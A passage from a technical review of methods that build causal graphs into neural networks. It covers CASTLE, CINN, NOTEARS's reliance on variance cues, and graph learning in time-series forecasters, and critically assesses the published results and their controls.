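Removing the acyclicity term raised the error on all six datasets, so the term seems to help. But removing it never raised the error the most of any term, and on four datasets it raised the error the least. We can also learn little about causation from this result, because a graph can be acyclic and entirely false. For example, putting the variables in a random order and allowing arrows only from earlier to later ones also produces a graph with no loops. Kyono and colleagues didn't test such a graph, so the benefit may come from acyclicity of any kind.

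Their mathematical analysis suggests that the benefit should fade as the training set grows. They prove an upper bound on the network's error on new data, and the acyclicity term in that bound is divided by the number of training samples.

### CASTLE+: masking rejected arrows

CASTLE only discourages the use of variables that aren't causes. Russo and Toni turned this into a strict rule in *Causal Discovery and Knowledge Injection for Contestable Neural Networks* (2023). They train CASTLE and keep an arrow from i to k if its strength exceeds both a threshold and the strength of the reverse arrow. (This excludes two-way arrows, but only the penalty discourages longer loops.) For every other arrow, they set the corresponding input weights to zero and hold them there while the rest of the network trains. Later work calls the masked network CASTLE+, although Russo and Toni use that name for one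 of their baselines.

Masking this one layer is enough because the sub-networks share hidden weights but process their inputs separately. If the graph has no arrow from age to income, the income sub-network never receives age, so its prediction cannot depend on age. The wildfire network did not rule out this kind of dependence.

People can also use the mask to correct the network. Russo and Toni propose showing the graph to experts, who can delete arrows or change the threshold. The network then retrains under the new mask, and the process repeats until nobody objects. Russo and Toni call such a network "contestable". Experts can forbid an arrow this way, but they can't yet require the network to use one.

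To demonstrate this, Russo and Toni used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They tried 10 to 15 thresholds and kept the graph that gave the best predictions. It had 46 arrows, including some from income to sex and age. They then deleted every arrow into sex, age, race or native country, because nothing else in the table could cause these. In a separate test, they started from a list of common-sense rules of this kind, without the automatic threshold. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve for models trained on 20,000 rows.

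| Network | Arrows allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CASTLE, no mask | 210 | 0.76 |
| Mask from common-sense rules only | 116 | 0.77 |
| Mask from the automatic graph | 46 | 0.86 |
| Mask from the automatic graph, impossible arrows deleted | 30 | 0.86 |

Russo and Toni stress that the corrected network predicts as well as the one with nonsensical arrows. But none of the deleted arrows led into income, so the income sub-network kept the same inputs. The deletions could affect its predictions only through the hidden weights it shares with the other sub-networks, so a large change in the score would have been surprising. Deleting an arrow that the income prediction relied on would be a harder test. Nearly all of the improvement over CASTLE came from the automatic threshold, while the human rules alone added 0.01.

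Results on other datasets were mixed. For Californian house prices, masking cut the error from 7.05 to 2.94 with 100 training rows, but raised it from 0.66 to 1.02 with 20,000. Russo and Toni write that performance worsens by at most 1%, but their own table shows a larger drop. A constraint that helps mainly when data are scarce would fit the theory behind CASTLE, but on the Adult data the benefit grew with the number of rows.

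### CINN: a neuron for each variable

Zhang, Wang and colleagues published the causality-informed neural network (CINN) in March 2026, in *Causality-Informed Neural Networks for Regularized Learning in Regression Problems*. They object that CASTLE may reconstruct a cause from its own effects, which ignores the direction of the causal graph's arrows. They build that direction into the order of CINN's layers.

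The procedure starts with a NOTEARS graph, which people then edit. The variables are then sorted into roots, which have only outgoing arrows, leaves, which have only incoming ones, and intermediate variables, which have both. Variables without arrows are dropped. The network takes only the roots as inputs and predicts the intermediate variables layer by layer in causal order, then the leaves. Each predicted variable has its own neuron, with ordinary hidden layers in between. Training minimises the total error over all the intermediate and leaf variables, including the target.

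Users can also specify the sign of an effect, for example that home values must not rise with crime, and training penalises violations. Because its many objectives can conflict, CINN uses PCGrad, which removes the part of one objective's gradient that works against another's.

Zhang and colleagues compared CINN with nine other methods by ten-fold cross-validation on five public datasets. They gave CASTLE+ the same edited graph as CINN. Since the variables are standardised, always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

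| Dataset | Early stopping | Dropout | CASTLE | CASTLE+ | CINN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Housing | 0.117 | 0.102 | 0.101 | 0.093 | 0.081 |
| Wine Quality | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.730 | 0.727 | 0.703 |
| Facebook Metrics | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.079 |
| Bioconcentration | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.283 | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| Community Crime | 0.407 | 0.383 | 0.380 | 0.368 | 0.318 |

Early stopping and dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, use no causal information. CINN did best on every dataset, by a clear margin on three and by very little on Bioconcentration. Its errors also varied less between folds. On Boston Housing the standard deviation was 0.005, compared with 0.036 for early stopping. CASTLE beat the best non-causal method by only 0.001 to 0.003 on each dataset.

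These comparisons depend heavily on how the researchers trained the networks. On the Facebook data, networks trained with early stopping had an error of 0.758 in Kyono and colleagues' experiments and 0.162 in these, a much larger difference than any between methods in the table.

### Where the gain on Boston Housing came from

The Boston Housing data describe 506 areas using 13 features, such as crime rate and average number of rooms, and the task is to predict the median home value. CINN used an edited version of the graph that NOTEARS found. Zhang and colleagues removed three arrows: from rooms to highway access, from rooms to the share of "lower status" residents, and from the pupil-teacher ratio to highway access. They also added one from crime to home value. To justify the changes, they imagine altering one variable with the others fixed, and ask whether the supposed effect would change.

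An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), lists the edits to all five graphs. The researchers removed 8 arrows and added 6 for Wine Quality, removed 22 and added 7 for Facebook Metrics, removed 42 and added 14 for Community Crime, and removed 3 for Bioconcentration. In the original wine graph, wine quality was a cause of sulphur dioxide content. That made quality a root, which CINN can't predict, so the researchers had to reverse an arrow before they could build the network.

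An ablation study on Boston Housing introduced the human knowledge in seven steps:

| Version of CINN | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned graph, no edits | 5 | 0.187 |
| Three arrows removed, one added | 8 | 0.091 |
| Five statements about the signs of effects added | 8 | 0.082 |

With the unedited graph, CINN did much worse than an ordinary network with early stopping, probably because the graph took away useful inputs. The false arrows into highway access and the share of lower-status residents turned both into variables to predict, so the network could not use them as inputs. Crime had no arrows and was left out. In the simulated heating system from the previous section, a graph with many false links still gave good forecasts. A false link there only added another route for information, whereas a single false arrow in CINN can remove an input.

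The edits thus changed the graph and the number of inputs at the same time, so it is unclear which change caused the fall from 0.187 to 0.091. Most of the fall came when the three arrows were removed and the two variables became inputs again.

It is also doubtful how much of the graph remains in the finished network. After the edits, home value belongs to the only intermediate layer. The network computes it from the eight inputs through two ordinary hidden layers, and Zhang and colleagues describe no mask for individual arrows. Every root can therefore influence the predicted home value, whether or not the graph has an arrow between them. For this target, the network differs from a standard one in three main ways:

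- It has eight inputs instead of 13.
- It also learns to predict five other variables during training.
- It has to respect the stated signs.

A standard network could include all of this without a causal graph. The extra targets might help by themselves, as practice tasks do in CASTLE. Separating the effects would require training an ordinary network on the same eight inputs, then adding the extra targets, and then the signs. The paper doesn't report these controls.

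The comparison with CASTLE+ is more informative because both methods had the same graph. Before CINN used people's statements about the signs of effects, its error was 0.091, compared with 0.093 for CASTLE+, a difference well within the variation between folds. Most of CINN's final lead on this dataset therefore seems to come from those statements. The drop in error from 0.101 for CASTLE to 0.093 for CASTLE+ comes closest to isolating the effect of the graph, but it includes the effect of the human edits and is also small compared with the variation between folds.

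None of the seven steps uses a random graph. The researchers consider only the unedited graph wrong, and its inputs also differ from those of the edited graph. A useful control would keep the same eight roots and shuffle the arrows below them. In the 2023 version, Zhang and colleagues leave the effect of mistakes in the graph to future work. Every published step also lowered the model's error. A sensible edit that raised it would have helped to show whether the gain comes from making the graph more accurate or just more convenient for prediction.

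### The variable-scale objection

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) give a more basic reason to doubt the learned graphs. They argue that NOTEARS owes much of its reputation to a feature of simulated data. In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect. A method that minimises squared error can find the direction of an arrow from that increase alone.

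Suppose A causes B, with B = A + noise, and both A and the noise have variance 1. B then has variance 2. The squared-error score of a graph is the variance of the cause plus the variance left in the effect once the cause is known.

| Data | Score of A → B | Score of B → A | Direction chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | A → B (correct) |
| A multiplied by 10 | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | B → A (wrong) |
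| Both standardised to variance 1 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | Tie |

Multiplying A by 10 could be just a change of units from centimetres to millimetres. Standardising makes the result independent of the units, but it also removes the cue.

Reisach and colleagues define varsortability as the share of directed paths in the true graph that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their simulations, which followed common practice. They wrote a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. This method matched NOTEARS on raw data. NOTEARS did far worse on standardised data and failed to recover even the set of graphs that imply the same independences as the true one. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected by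 chance.

Zhang and colleagues standardise their continuous variables before discovery, as do Kyono and colleagues and Russo and Toni. CINN's accuracy therefore can't come from the variance cue. But the method that produces its graph performs poorly without that cue, so we should expect many wrong arrows. The arrows from wine quality to sulphur dioxide and from income to sex look like such errors.

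The most substantial reply concerns nonlinearity. With linear equations and Gaussian noise of unknown size, standardised data leave causal directions undetermined, but strictly nonlinear equations can reveal the direction whatever the units, provided the noise is independent and additive and there are no hidden confounders. Zhang and colleagues used a nonlinear version of NOTEARS for Boston Housing, and the theoretical results of Reisach and colleagues cover only linear models. It is less clear whether the nonlinear version does better in practice. On simulated nonlinear data of the kind used to test it, sorting variables by variance also beat random ordering by a wide margin, and Reisach and colleagues leave the nonlinear version's performance on standardised data to future research.

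One could also keep the original units where they are meaningful. Reisach and colleagues allow for this but point out that shared units aren't enough. For example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target. Both are lengths, but the cause may well vary more than the effect.

Kyono and colleagues answer more simply that a graph only has to improve prediction. That is a fair defence of using CASTLE to reduce overfitting, but not of reading its graph as a list of causes. People can repair the graph by editing it, as Zhang and colleagues propose, but the more arrows they have to correct, the more the graph reflects what they already believed.

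Standardising the variables doesn't make simulations a fair test either. In a simulated chain of causes, the correlation between neighbouring variables tends to grow along the chain, and this pattern survives standardising. Reisach and colleagues used it to identify the direction of chains correctly more often than chance. Kyono and colleagues' linear simulations also generate each variable by adding noise to its causes, so a similar pattern may have helped CASTLE favour causes over effects.

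### Whether anyone can read or contest the graph

Russo and Toni measured how sparse their networks were and how well they predicted. The final Adult network has one seventh as many input connections as CASTLE, which they consider a gain in interpretability. Fewer connections leave less to inspect. The mask also shows for certain which variables a prediction can depend on, an advantage over most of the networks described so far, but it doesn't show how strongly the prediction depends on them or in which direction.

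Russo and Toni's claim that experts can contest the network is partly established. If someone deletes an arrow, the network will change accordingly. But they have not shown that experts can tell which arrows to delete, and they leave user studies to future work. They made the Adult corrections themselves, using assumptions that they chose for illustration and admit are open to dispute. They also simulated expert help by supplying 20% of the true arrows in artificial data. This improved the recovery of the graph when data were scarce, but few real experts would be as accurate.

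Zhang and colleagues write that CINN lets data scientists, regulators and executives "align on the fundamental mechanics" of the network's decisions, but they report no test of this. The Boston Housing graph could even mislead them, since the network can use an input even when no arrow connects it to home value. The 2023 version suggests that users could ask what would happen under an intervention by cutting a variable's incoming arrows and fixing its value, but it doesn't try this either.

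The Adult example suggests that a readable graph can help people spot errors, since anyone can see that income does not cause a person's sex. But the arrow from income to sex had no direct part in predicting income. To find an error that matters for the prediction, a reader would have to notice a wrong arrow leading into income, where a false cause is likely to look more plausible.

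## Learning the graph and the forecaster together

CASTLE learned its graph and its predictor at the same time, but used the graph mainly to reduce overfitting. Many GNNs for time series go further by passing messages over a graph whose adjacency matrix is trainable, so an edge survives if it lowers the forecast error. This avoids the problem CINN had with the Boston Housing data, where false edges removed useful inputs before training began. But it also removes the step at which an independence test or an expert might have rejected an edge that improves the forecast but isn't causal.

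### How a forecast error can train a graph

Gradient training changes each number in a network in the direction that lowers the error, and an entry of the adjacency matrix can be one of those numbers. Suppose a forecaster predicts tomorrow's river level as

river + ½ × A × soil

where A is the entry for the edge from soil moisture to the river. The river is at 6, soil moisture is at 4 and A is 0.5, so the forecast is 7. If the river in fact reaches 8, the squared error is 1. With A at 0.6, the forecast would have been 7.2 and the error 0.64, so training raises A. It would do the same if soil moisture had no effect on the river and merely tended to be high before the river rose.

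The 207 traffic sensors in one popular dataset allow 42,642 directed edges. Most models give each node a vector and calculate an edge's score from the vectors of its two nodes, instead of training a separate number for each edge. Designers usually want to keep only a few edges, to save computing and limit overfitting. But gradient training can't directly learn which edges to keep, because a small change in an edge's score usually doesn't change whether the edge is kept.

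One solution is top-K selection, which keeps each node's K highest-scoring neighbours and drops the rest. If K is 2 and the scores are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, the third neighbour sends no messages. A small change in its score has no effect on the forecast, so training provides no signal to raise that score, even if this neighbour would have been the most useful.

The alternative is Gumbel-softmax sampling, which treats the score as a probability θ and draws the edge at random. For a single edge, the draw is

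a = σ([log(θ/(1−θ)) + log(u/(1−u))] / τ)

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, σ squeezes any number into that range, and τ is a setting called the temperature. If θ is 0.8 and u is 0.4, then a is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.9999 at 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives nearly a yes-or-no answer, and the answer is yes in 80% of draws. Because a changes smoothly with θ, training can adjust θ. The drawbacks are that the gradients are biased and that the designer needs a further penalty to keep the graph sparse.

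Zügner, Aubet and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Joint Graph Inference and Forecasting*, compared four models that use these methods.

| Model | Source of the node vectors | Selection of edges | Graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTS | The node's whole training series | Gumbel-softmax | One for all inputs |
| MTGNN | Trainable numbers, two vectors per node | Top K | One for all inputs |
| GDN | Trainable numbers, one vector per node | Top K by similarity of the vectors | One for all inputs |
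| NRI | The recent data in the current input | Gumbel-softmax | A new one for each input |

The models then pass messages over the graph in different ways. GTS is a recurrent network that averages over each node's neighbours at every time step. MTGNN alternates message passing with convolutions over time. GDN, built to detect faulty readings, weights each node's neighbours by attention. NRI can have several types of edge, each with its own kind of message, but it stores a graph for every input, which limits it to about 50 nodes.

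None of the four models checks for hidden confounders, and the closest causal interpretation of their edges is Granger causality. MTGNN gives each edge a single direction, but only because it calculates the score from i to j as minus the score from j to i and sets negative scores to zero. It therefore can't show influence in both directions, even if the data contain it.

### Replacing the learned graph

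To find out what the learned graphs contribute, Zügner and colleagues switched off the graph-learning part of each model and used the true graph, a sparse random graph or no graph instead. They used ten datasets, including road traffic, water treatment, electricity use and exchange rates, and averaged the results over five training runs. The table shows results for METR-LA, which records traffic speeds at 207 points in Los Angeles. The percentages are changes in the error of forecasts twelve steps ahead, relative to the same model with its own learned graph. The "true" graph is based on distances along the roads.

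| Model | True graph | Random graph | No graph | Correlation of edges between runs | Correlation of edges with the road graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTS | +3.27% | +4.10% | +22.20% | 0.264 | −0.046 |
| MTGNN | −9.85% | −0.03% | +0.61% | −0.001 | −0.015 |
| GDN | +4.87% | +3.68% | Not tested | 0.356 | 0.212 |
| NRI | −7.69% | −5.90% | Not tested | 0.44 | −0.24 |

MTGNN did equally well with its learned graph and a random one, so its graph learning contributed nothing here. The road graph cut the error by almost 10%, so the forecaster could have benefited from a better graph. Zügner and colleagues suspect that top-K selection and the function that squashes the scores leave the node vectors with almost no gradient. The lack of correlation between runs fits this explanation, since each run would keep a graph close to its random starting point if training barely moved the vectors.

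GTS had a much larger error without any graph, but a random graph removed most of that increase. The percentages for GTS imply an error of about 3.62 with the learned graph, but the paper's full results list 3.70. Relative to 3.70, the random graph raised the error by only 1.9%, and the road graph by 1.0%.

GDN's graph was the only one with a noticeable positive correlation with the road graph, but giving GDN the road graph itself made its forecasts worse. The road graph may be a poor standard for judging learned graphs, because traffic at distant points can rise and fall together.

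The random graphs were also not very restrictive. Each sensor had about 30 random neighbours, so about 99% of the sensor pairs in METR-LA were within two steps of each other, and GTS passes messages two steps at a time. A random graph with three neighbours per sensor would have been a harder test of whether the particular edges matter.

Some results do favour graphs. GTS had a 10% lower error on METR-LA than an LSTM that received all the series. On a synthetic dataset in which values spread between neighbours, its error was about half the LSTM's. The process that produced those data closely resembles the message passing in GTS, so the model should do well on them.

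The largest published effect of a graph on real data is for SWaT, a dataset from 51 sensors in a water treatment plant. Replacing the learned graph with a random one raised GTS's error by 24%, and removing the graph raised it by 92%. The same discrepancy affects these figures. In the full results, GTS's error is 0.387. Relative to that, removing the graph raised the error by 48%, but a random graph lowered it by 4%, well within the variation between runs. So GTS needs some sparse graph on these data, but it is unclear whether it has to be the learned one. The LSTM's error was 0.432, about one standard error above GTS's and far below those of the other three GNNs.

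### Graphs that agree with each other but not with the truth

Two synthetic datasets provide a better test of structural accuracy, because Zügner and colleagues generated them from known graphs of 100 nodes. The correlation between the learned and true edges was between 0.00 and 0.04 for all four models. Some models nonetheless learned quite similar edges from run to run. On the diffusion dataset, NRI's learned edges had a correlation of 0.85 between runs and 0.02 with the true edges.

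A learned graph can fail to match the true one because the true graph barely improves the forecast, so the forecast error provides almost no signal for finding it. In the second dataset, each series is a weighted mixture of its parents in a DAG. Giving GTS the true DAG lowered its error by only 0.5%, and giving it no graph changed the error by 0.02%.

That can't explain the result on the diffusion dataset, where using the true graph cut NRI's error by 45%. The problem there seems to be the search for a graph, since training repeatedly ended with a graph other than the true one.

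A training term that pulls the learned graphs towards a known graph can make them look more plausible. With such a term, the correlation between GTS's edges and the Los Angeles roads rose from −0.046 to 0.523, and the correlation between graphs from different runs rose to 0.493. But the resemblance to the roads then comes from the map the researchers supplied.

### A better way to search, and a stronger case for learned edges

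Cini, Zambon and Alippi (2023), in *Sparse Graph Learning from Spatiotemporal Time Series*, tried to improve the search. Their method keeps a probability for each possible edge, samples a whole graph, and measures the forecast error with that graph. It then adjusts the probabilities using the average, over sampled graphs A, of

(error with A − reference error) × gradient of log p(A)

The reference is the error with the most typical graph under the current probabilities. If that graph gives an error of 12, training makes a sampled graph's edges more likely when its error is 10 and less likely when its error is 14. Unlike Gumbel-softmax sampling, this method doesn't need edges that are only partly present, so the gradient estimates are unbiased and the network only has to compute messages along the edges in the sample. The estimates are noisy, but subtracting the reference error made learning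 much faster.

The method recovered a graph with 30 nodes and 98 edges from simulated data when the researchers supplied the equations that generated the data. When they also trained the equations' coefficients, it quickly reached the lowest possible error. Gumbel-softmax sampling learned faster on the easier version of this joint task but stopped at a higher error. These results show that training on forecast error can recover the true graph under favourable conditions. The conditions were favourable here because the forecaster had the same form as the process behind the data, there were no hidden variables, and the record was 30,000 steps long.

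Real traffic doesn't meet those conditions. Cini and colleagues gave the same forecaster different graphs, again averaging over several runs. They compared this forecaster with a full-attention model, in which the forecast for each sensor can use data from every other sensor.

| Graph | Los Angeles, 15 minutes ahead | Los Angeles, 60 minutes ahead | San Francisco Bay Area, 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
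| Learned | 2.725 | 3.412 | 1.873 |
| Roads | 2.720 | 3.556 | 1.993 |
| Random | 2.801 | 3.517 | 1.897 |
| Each sensor on its own | 2.842 | 3.740 | 2.013 |
| Full attention | 2.727 | 3.411 | 1.929 |

A random graph beat the road graph in both regions for forecasts an hour ahead. The road graph was clearly better at 15 minutes, when nearby traffic should matter most, so the random graph may have helped at an hour by linking distant sensors. Cini and colleagues conclude that having the true graph isn't decisive on some datasets.

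The learned graph beat the random one by 3.0% in Los Angeles and 1.3% in the Bay Area at 60 minutes. The random graphs were about as dense as the learned ones, so the choice of edges made a modest difference. This is better evidence for learned edges than the results for GTS and MTGNN. It is less certain that the constraint improves accuracy. In Los Angeles the learned graph only tied with full attention. In the Bay Area it was 3% better, but memory limits forced the researchers to train the full-attention model there with smaller batches.

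A test on air pollution suggests that a learned graph can replace one built from the locations of monitoring stations. Cini and colleagues trained a forecaster on stations in Tianjin, froze it, and learned only a new graph for Beijing. The error was 9.55, compared with 9.43 for a forecaster trained on Beijing with a graph of nearby stations, and 10.21 for a network without a graph. But similar errors don't show that the learned graph has the same edges as the location-based one, and an edge between nearby stations doesn't establish a causal link either.

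### Causal Local States: recovering a known network

In August 2026, Braun and colleagues tested joint learning on three simulated systems where the true graph can be read from the equations. The predictor in their method, Causal Local States, is mostly a linear regression on recent values and nonlinear functions of them, such as products. This approach is called next-generation reservoir computing. The method doesn't use a GNN, but the graph has the same role as in one, because the forecast for each variable uses only that variable and its neighbours.

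The method chooses the neighbours of one variable at a time:

1. It ranks all the other variables by a measure of influence. One such measure is transfer entropy, the amount by which another variable's past reduces the uncertainty about this variable's next value.
2. It trains a predictor on the top-ranked variable, then on the top two, and so on. It moves to a larger set only if that cuts the error by at least 3% or 5%, depending on the system.
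3. It removes neighbours one by one, as long as each removal raises the error by no more than the same percentage.

The predictor ideally doesn't see the variable's own past during this selection, because the last value often predicts the next one so well that even irrelevant neighbours would seem to give good forecasts. Braun and colleagues add the variable's own past back for the final forecasts.

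The first system combines two sets of chaotic equations, Lorenz and Rössler, with three variables each and no links between the sets. The influence scores alone are not enough to recover its graph. One Rössler variable has a true parent with a transfer entropy of 0.37, but all three unrelated Lorenz variables score higher, between 0.42 and 0.46. Any cut-off that kept the parent would also keep these three false neighbours, which the later steps removed.

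With 15 such pairs, or 90 variables, the method found over 80% of the true neighbours and almost no false ones, and its forecasts stayed accurate for about 1,000 steps. A single unconstrained model of all 90 variables failed completely, but the comparison is unfair because that model left out the nonlinear terms, which would have needed too much memory.

The second system, Lorenz96, has 40 variables in a ring, and three others directly affect each one. The method found every true parent in all ten runs. It also kept many variables that were not parents, and listed 8.25 neighbours per variable on average, so about 64% of its links were false. The forecasts were as good as those with the true graph. They stayed accurate for 5.31 Lyapunov times, compared with 5.18 for the true graph, a difference well within the variation between runs. (A Lyapunov time is the time in which a small error grows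 by a factor of about 2.7.)

Nearly all the false neighbours were within four places on the ring. Braun and colleagues point out that a variable's behaviour in such a system contains information about the variables it interacts with, so a nearby variable can be informative without being a direct cause. They also acknowledge that the selection may have overfitted slightly.

The third system is a simulation of the phases of oscillators connected like the British high-voltage grid, with 120 nodes and 165 two-way links. Braun and colleagues tried two predictors. One used sines and cosines of each node's phase. The other used the sine of the difference between two nodes' phases, which is also how the nodes interact in the simulation.

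| Predictor | True links found | Non-links wrongly included |
|---|---|---|
| Sines and cosines | 82.2% | 1.47% |
| Sines of phase differences | 96.1% | 1.87% |

Braun and colleagues describe the second result as an almost exact reconstruction. The percentages make it look better than it is because the grid is so sparse, with 330 directed links and almost 14,000 ordered pairs of nodes without one. At those percentages, the better predictor found about 317 true links and 260 false ones, so about 45% of the links it found were false.

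The better predictor again forecast about as well with the graph it had selected as with the true one. The other predictor's forecasts lasted a median of 601 steps with the true graph but only 140 with its selected graph. That graph had slightly fewer false links than the better predictor's but missed about 59 true links, compared with 13, so the missing links probably caused the shorter forecasts. A graph can support good forecasts despite many false links, as long as it leaves out few important true ones, but such a graph is a poor guide to the causes.

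Causal Local States has one advantage for interpretation, which is that the graph accurately shows which variables the forecaster could use, because each one-step forecast can depend only on the variables in the list. Braun and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real measurements, where noise and unmeasured variables would make selecting the variables harder.

### Mask2Cause: one matrix for the whole network

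Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani (2026), in *Mask2Cause*, trained a graph inside a Transformer, a network in which each item gathers information from the others in proportion to weights called attention. Each item here is the recent history of one variable. A learned matrix Â, with entries between 0 and 1, scales the attention:

attention of i to j ∝ Âᵢⱼ × exp(scoreᵢⱼ)

If two variables have the same score but entries of 1 and 0.01 in Â, the first receives about 99% of the attention that the two share. Training minimises the forecast error plus a penalty on the average entry of Â. The researchers then apply a threshold to Â, the same matrix that limits the network, and report the result as the graph. All layers share Â. When Muhammad and colleagues let each layer learn its own matrix and averaged the matrices afterwards, recovery of the true graph became clearly worse.

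They measured recovery as the probability that a true edge has a higher entry than a false one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Data | Variables | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated linear systems and Lorenz96 | 10 | 0.99–1.00 |
| The same systems, larger | 100 | 0.87–0.95 |
| CausalTime: series generated by models of real traffic, air quality and patients | 20–36 | 0.68–0.90 |
| DREAM3: simulated gene networks | 100 | 0.53–0.70 |

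These results are far better than the near-zero correlations Zügner and colleagues found on their synthetic data, although the datasets and measures differ. Recovery is nearly perfect on small simulations but only a little above chance on the gene networks, which have just 46 series of 21 time points each.

The choice of error measure also determines which edges a forecaster can find. Suppose X makes Y more volatile without changing its average. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the same with or without X, so keeping the edge does not reduce the error. On simulated data where every link was of this kind, the version of Mask2Cause trained on squared error scored 0.521 for edge recovery. A version that also predicted the variance of each forecast scored 1.000.

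Muhammad and colleagues used the graph learned by Mask2Cause to choose inputs for a separate forecaster, which they tested on ETTh1, a set of real measurements of an electricity transformer, including its temperature. The forecaster had an error of 0.179 with all 42 possible edges, 0.169 with the 19 that Mask2Cause selected, and 0.178 with a random graph of the same density. A rival method's graph of three edges did slightly worse than its random control (0.176 against 0.174). Muhammad and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, which is reasonable for such small differences. It agrees with the traffic results of Cini and colleagues, which also suggest that learned edges can beat random ones by a few per cent.

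### HCLSM: a causal matrix with no edges

A trainable graph can also disappear. *HCLSM* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) describes a world model (a network that predicts how a scene will change) trained on videos of a robot pushing a T-shaped block. The network divides each frame among 32 "slots", which are supposed to represent objects, and a GNN passes messages between them. A separate matrix is meant to hold the causal graph. Its edges are sampled with Gumbel-softmax, and training penalises the number of edges and, through the NOTEARS function, any loops.

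All the weights in this matrix fell to zero. An empty graph has no edges or loops, so it incurs neither penalty, and only a rise in forecast error could have kept the weights above zero. But the slots exchanged messages through the GNN's own edge weights, so emptying the causal matrix probably raised the error little or not at all. In Mask2Cause, all exchange between variables goes through the learned matrix, so deleting a useful edge raises the error.

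Jaber and Jaber report the collapse and treat the GNN's edge weights as the causal signal instead. They have not checked whether these weights match real causes, so the paper's claim that the weights "reveal which objects influence which" is untested. The weights would be hard to read in any case, because the model spread each of the three objects in the scene over about ten slots. The evidence is also thin, with only one dataset and two successful training runs out of four.

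Training the slots to represent separate regions raised the prediction error from 0.002 to 0.008. The two versions predict different internal representations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But Jaber and Jaber's explanation for the difference is that information spread across all the slots is easier to predict than information about separate objects. If so, training a forecaster to reduce prediction error pushes it somewhat away from the structure that would make it readable.

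### Why the true graph may not forecast best

Under the causal Markov condition, the true causal graph should give the best forecasts, provided there is enough data to estimate every effect and no important causes are unmeasured.

When data are limited, a weak true edge can add more estimation error than information. Some edges also matter much more than others. Braun and colleagues removed single links from the true British grid, retrained the forecaster, and counted a node as affected if its forecasts stayed accurate for over five steps more or fewer than before. Some removals affected many nodes and others only a few. A structural accuracy score that counts every missing edge equally would not show this difference.

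Edges also matter unequally because some are redundant. If five neighbours of a node move exactly together, any one of them provides the same information as all five, so a forecaster needs only one of the edges, even though a causal graph should include them all.

Muhammad and colleagues also used their graphs to prune the inputs of four other kinds of forecaster, and the more accurate graphs were not more useful for this. On the simulated linear systems, where Mask2Cause recovered the graph almost perfectly, pruning raised the error by 4% to 6% for three of the four forecasters. On the gene networks, where Mask2Cause recovered the graph poorly, pruning cut the error by 31% to 41%.

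The gene networks have 100 variables and very little data, so removing almost any inputs should reduce overfitting. Graphs from another method, CUTS+, had recovery scores between 0.51 and 0.59 on these networks, and pruning with them was only about 1% to 11% less effective, so most of the gain seems to come from having fewer inputs. The rise in error on the linear systems is harder to explain, since the true parents should be sufficient. This may be because the pruned forecasters received only the latest value of each parent, while the unpruned ones received longer histories.

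### A false edge that improves the forecast

Hidden causes create a gap between the true graph and the best forecasting graph that no amount of data can close. In the example from Braun and colleagues given earlier, a hidden process H drives both X and Y:

X(t) = H(t−1) + noise, Y(t) = H(t−2) + noise

H takes a fresh random value at each step, and H and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to forecast Y(t+1), which equals H(t−1) + noise. Without X, the best forecast is 0, and its error variance is the variance of Y, 1 + 1 = 2.

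X(t) contains the same H(t−1). Its covariance with Y(t+1) is therefore 1, and its own variance is 2. The best linear forecast multiplies X(t) by the covariance divided by the variance, which is ½. The error variance is then

2 − 1²/2 = 1.5

A forecaster trained on these data will therefore learn an edge from X to Y, although X does not cause Y.

Muhammad and colleagues tested a similar situation by adding a hidden variable that drove four of the ten observed variables. On linear systems, Mask2Cause's recovery score fell from 1.00 to about 0.80, and false edges among the four affected variables had entries 10% to 22% higher than other false edges. On Lorenz96, the hidden variable had almost no effect. They suggest that the nonlinear dynamics obscured its traces.

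The best argument for leaving out such edges is that they may fail when conditions change. Suppose someone replaces the sensor for X with a faulty one, whose readings are pure noise with the same variance as before. The forecaster still multiplies X by ½, which adds ¼ × 2 = 0.5 to the error variance. The total is then 2.5, compared with 2 without the edge. The edge is worth keeping only if X remains informative more than half the time.

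A forecaster that relies on a true causal edge can also become less accurate. If H were measured, a forecaster could use it to reduce the error variance to 1. If H then stopped affecting Y but Y's variance stayed the same, the error variance would rise to 3. A causal edge remains reliable under changes that leave its mechanism intact, such as someone setting the cause to a new value, but a forecaster using it can lose accuracy when the mechanism changes. A forecaster that will run under stable conditions may therefore do better with the false edge from X to Y.

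The false edge does the most harm when someone acts on it. If an operator forces X up to 4 to raise Y, the forecast for Y becomes 2, but Y itself does not respond. The edge correctly shows that the forecaster uses X to predict Y, but X does not cause Y, and the operator could not have learned this from the forecaster's past accuracy.

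## Predicting the effects of switching genes on and off

Biologists can now change the activity of thousands of genes and measure the results, so they can check a learned causal graph by experiment.

### What the experiments measure

In a Perturb-seq experiment, researchers use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter one gene, or sometimes two, in each of many thousands of cells. Many experiments use a version of CRISPR that reduces a gene's activity, which is called a knockdown. The researchers then count the RNA molecules made from each gene in each cell to measure how strongly the cell was expressing that gene. Counting destroys the cell, so researchers compare altered cells with unaltered control cells because they can't measure the same cell before and after.

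Much of the work uses data on K562, a line of human leukaemia cells. The version in *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) has 10,691 control cells and about 152,000 cells with one of 622 genes knocked down.

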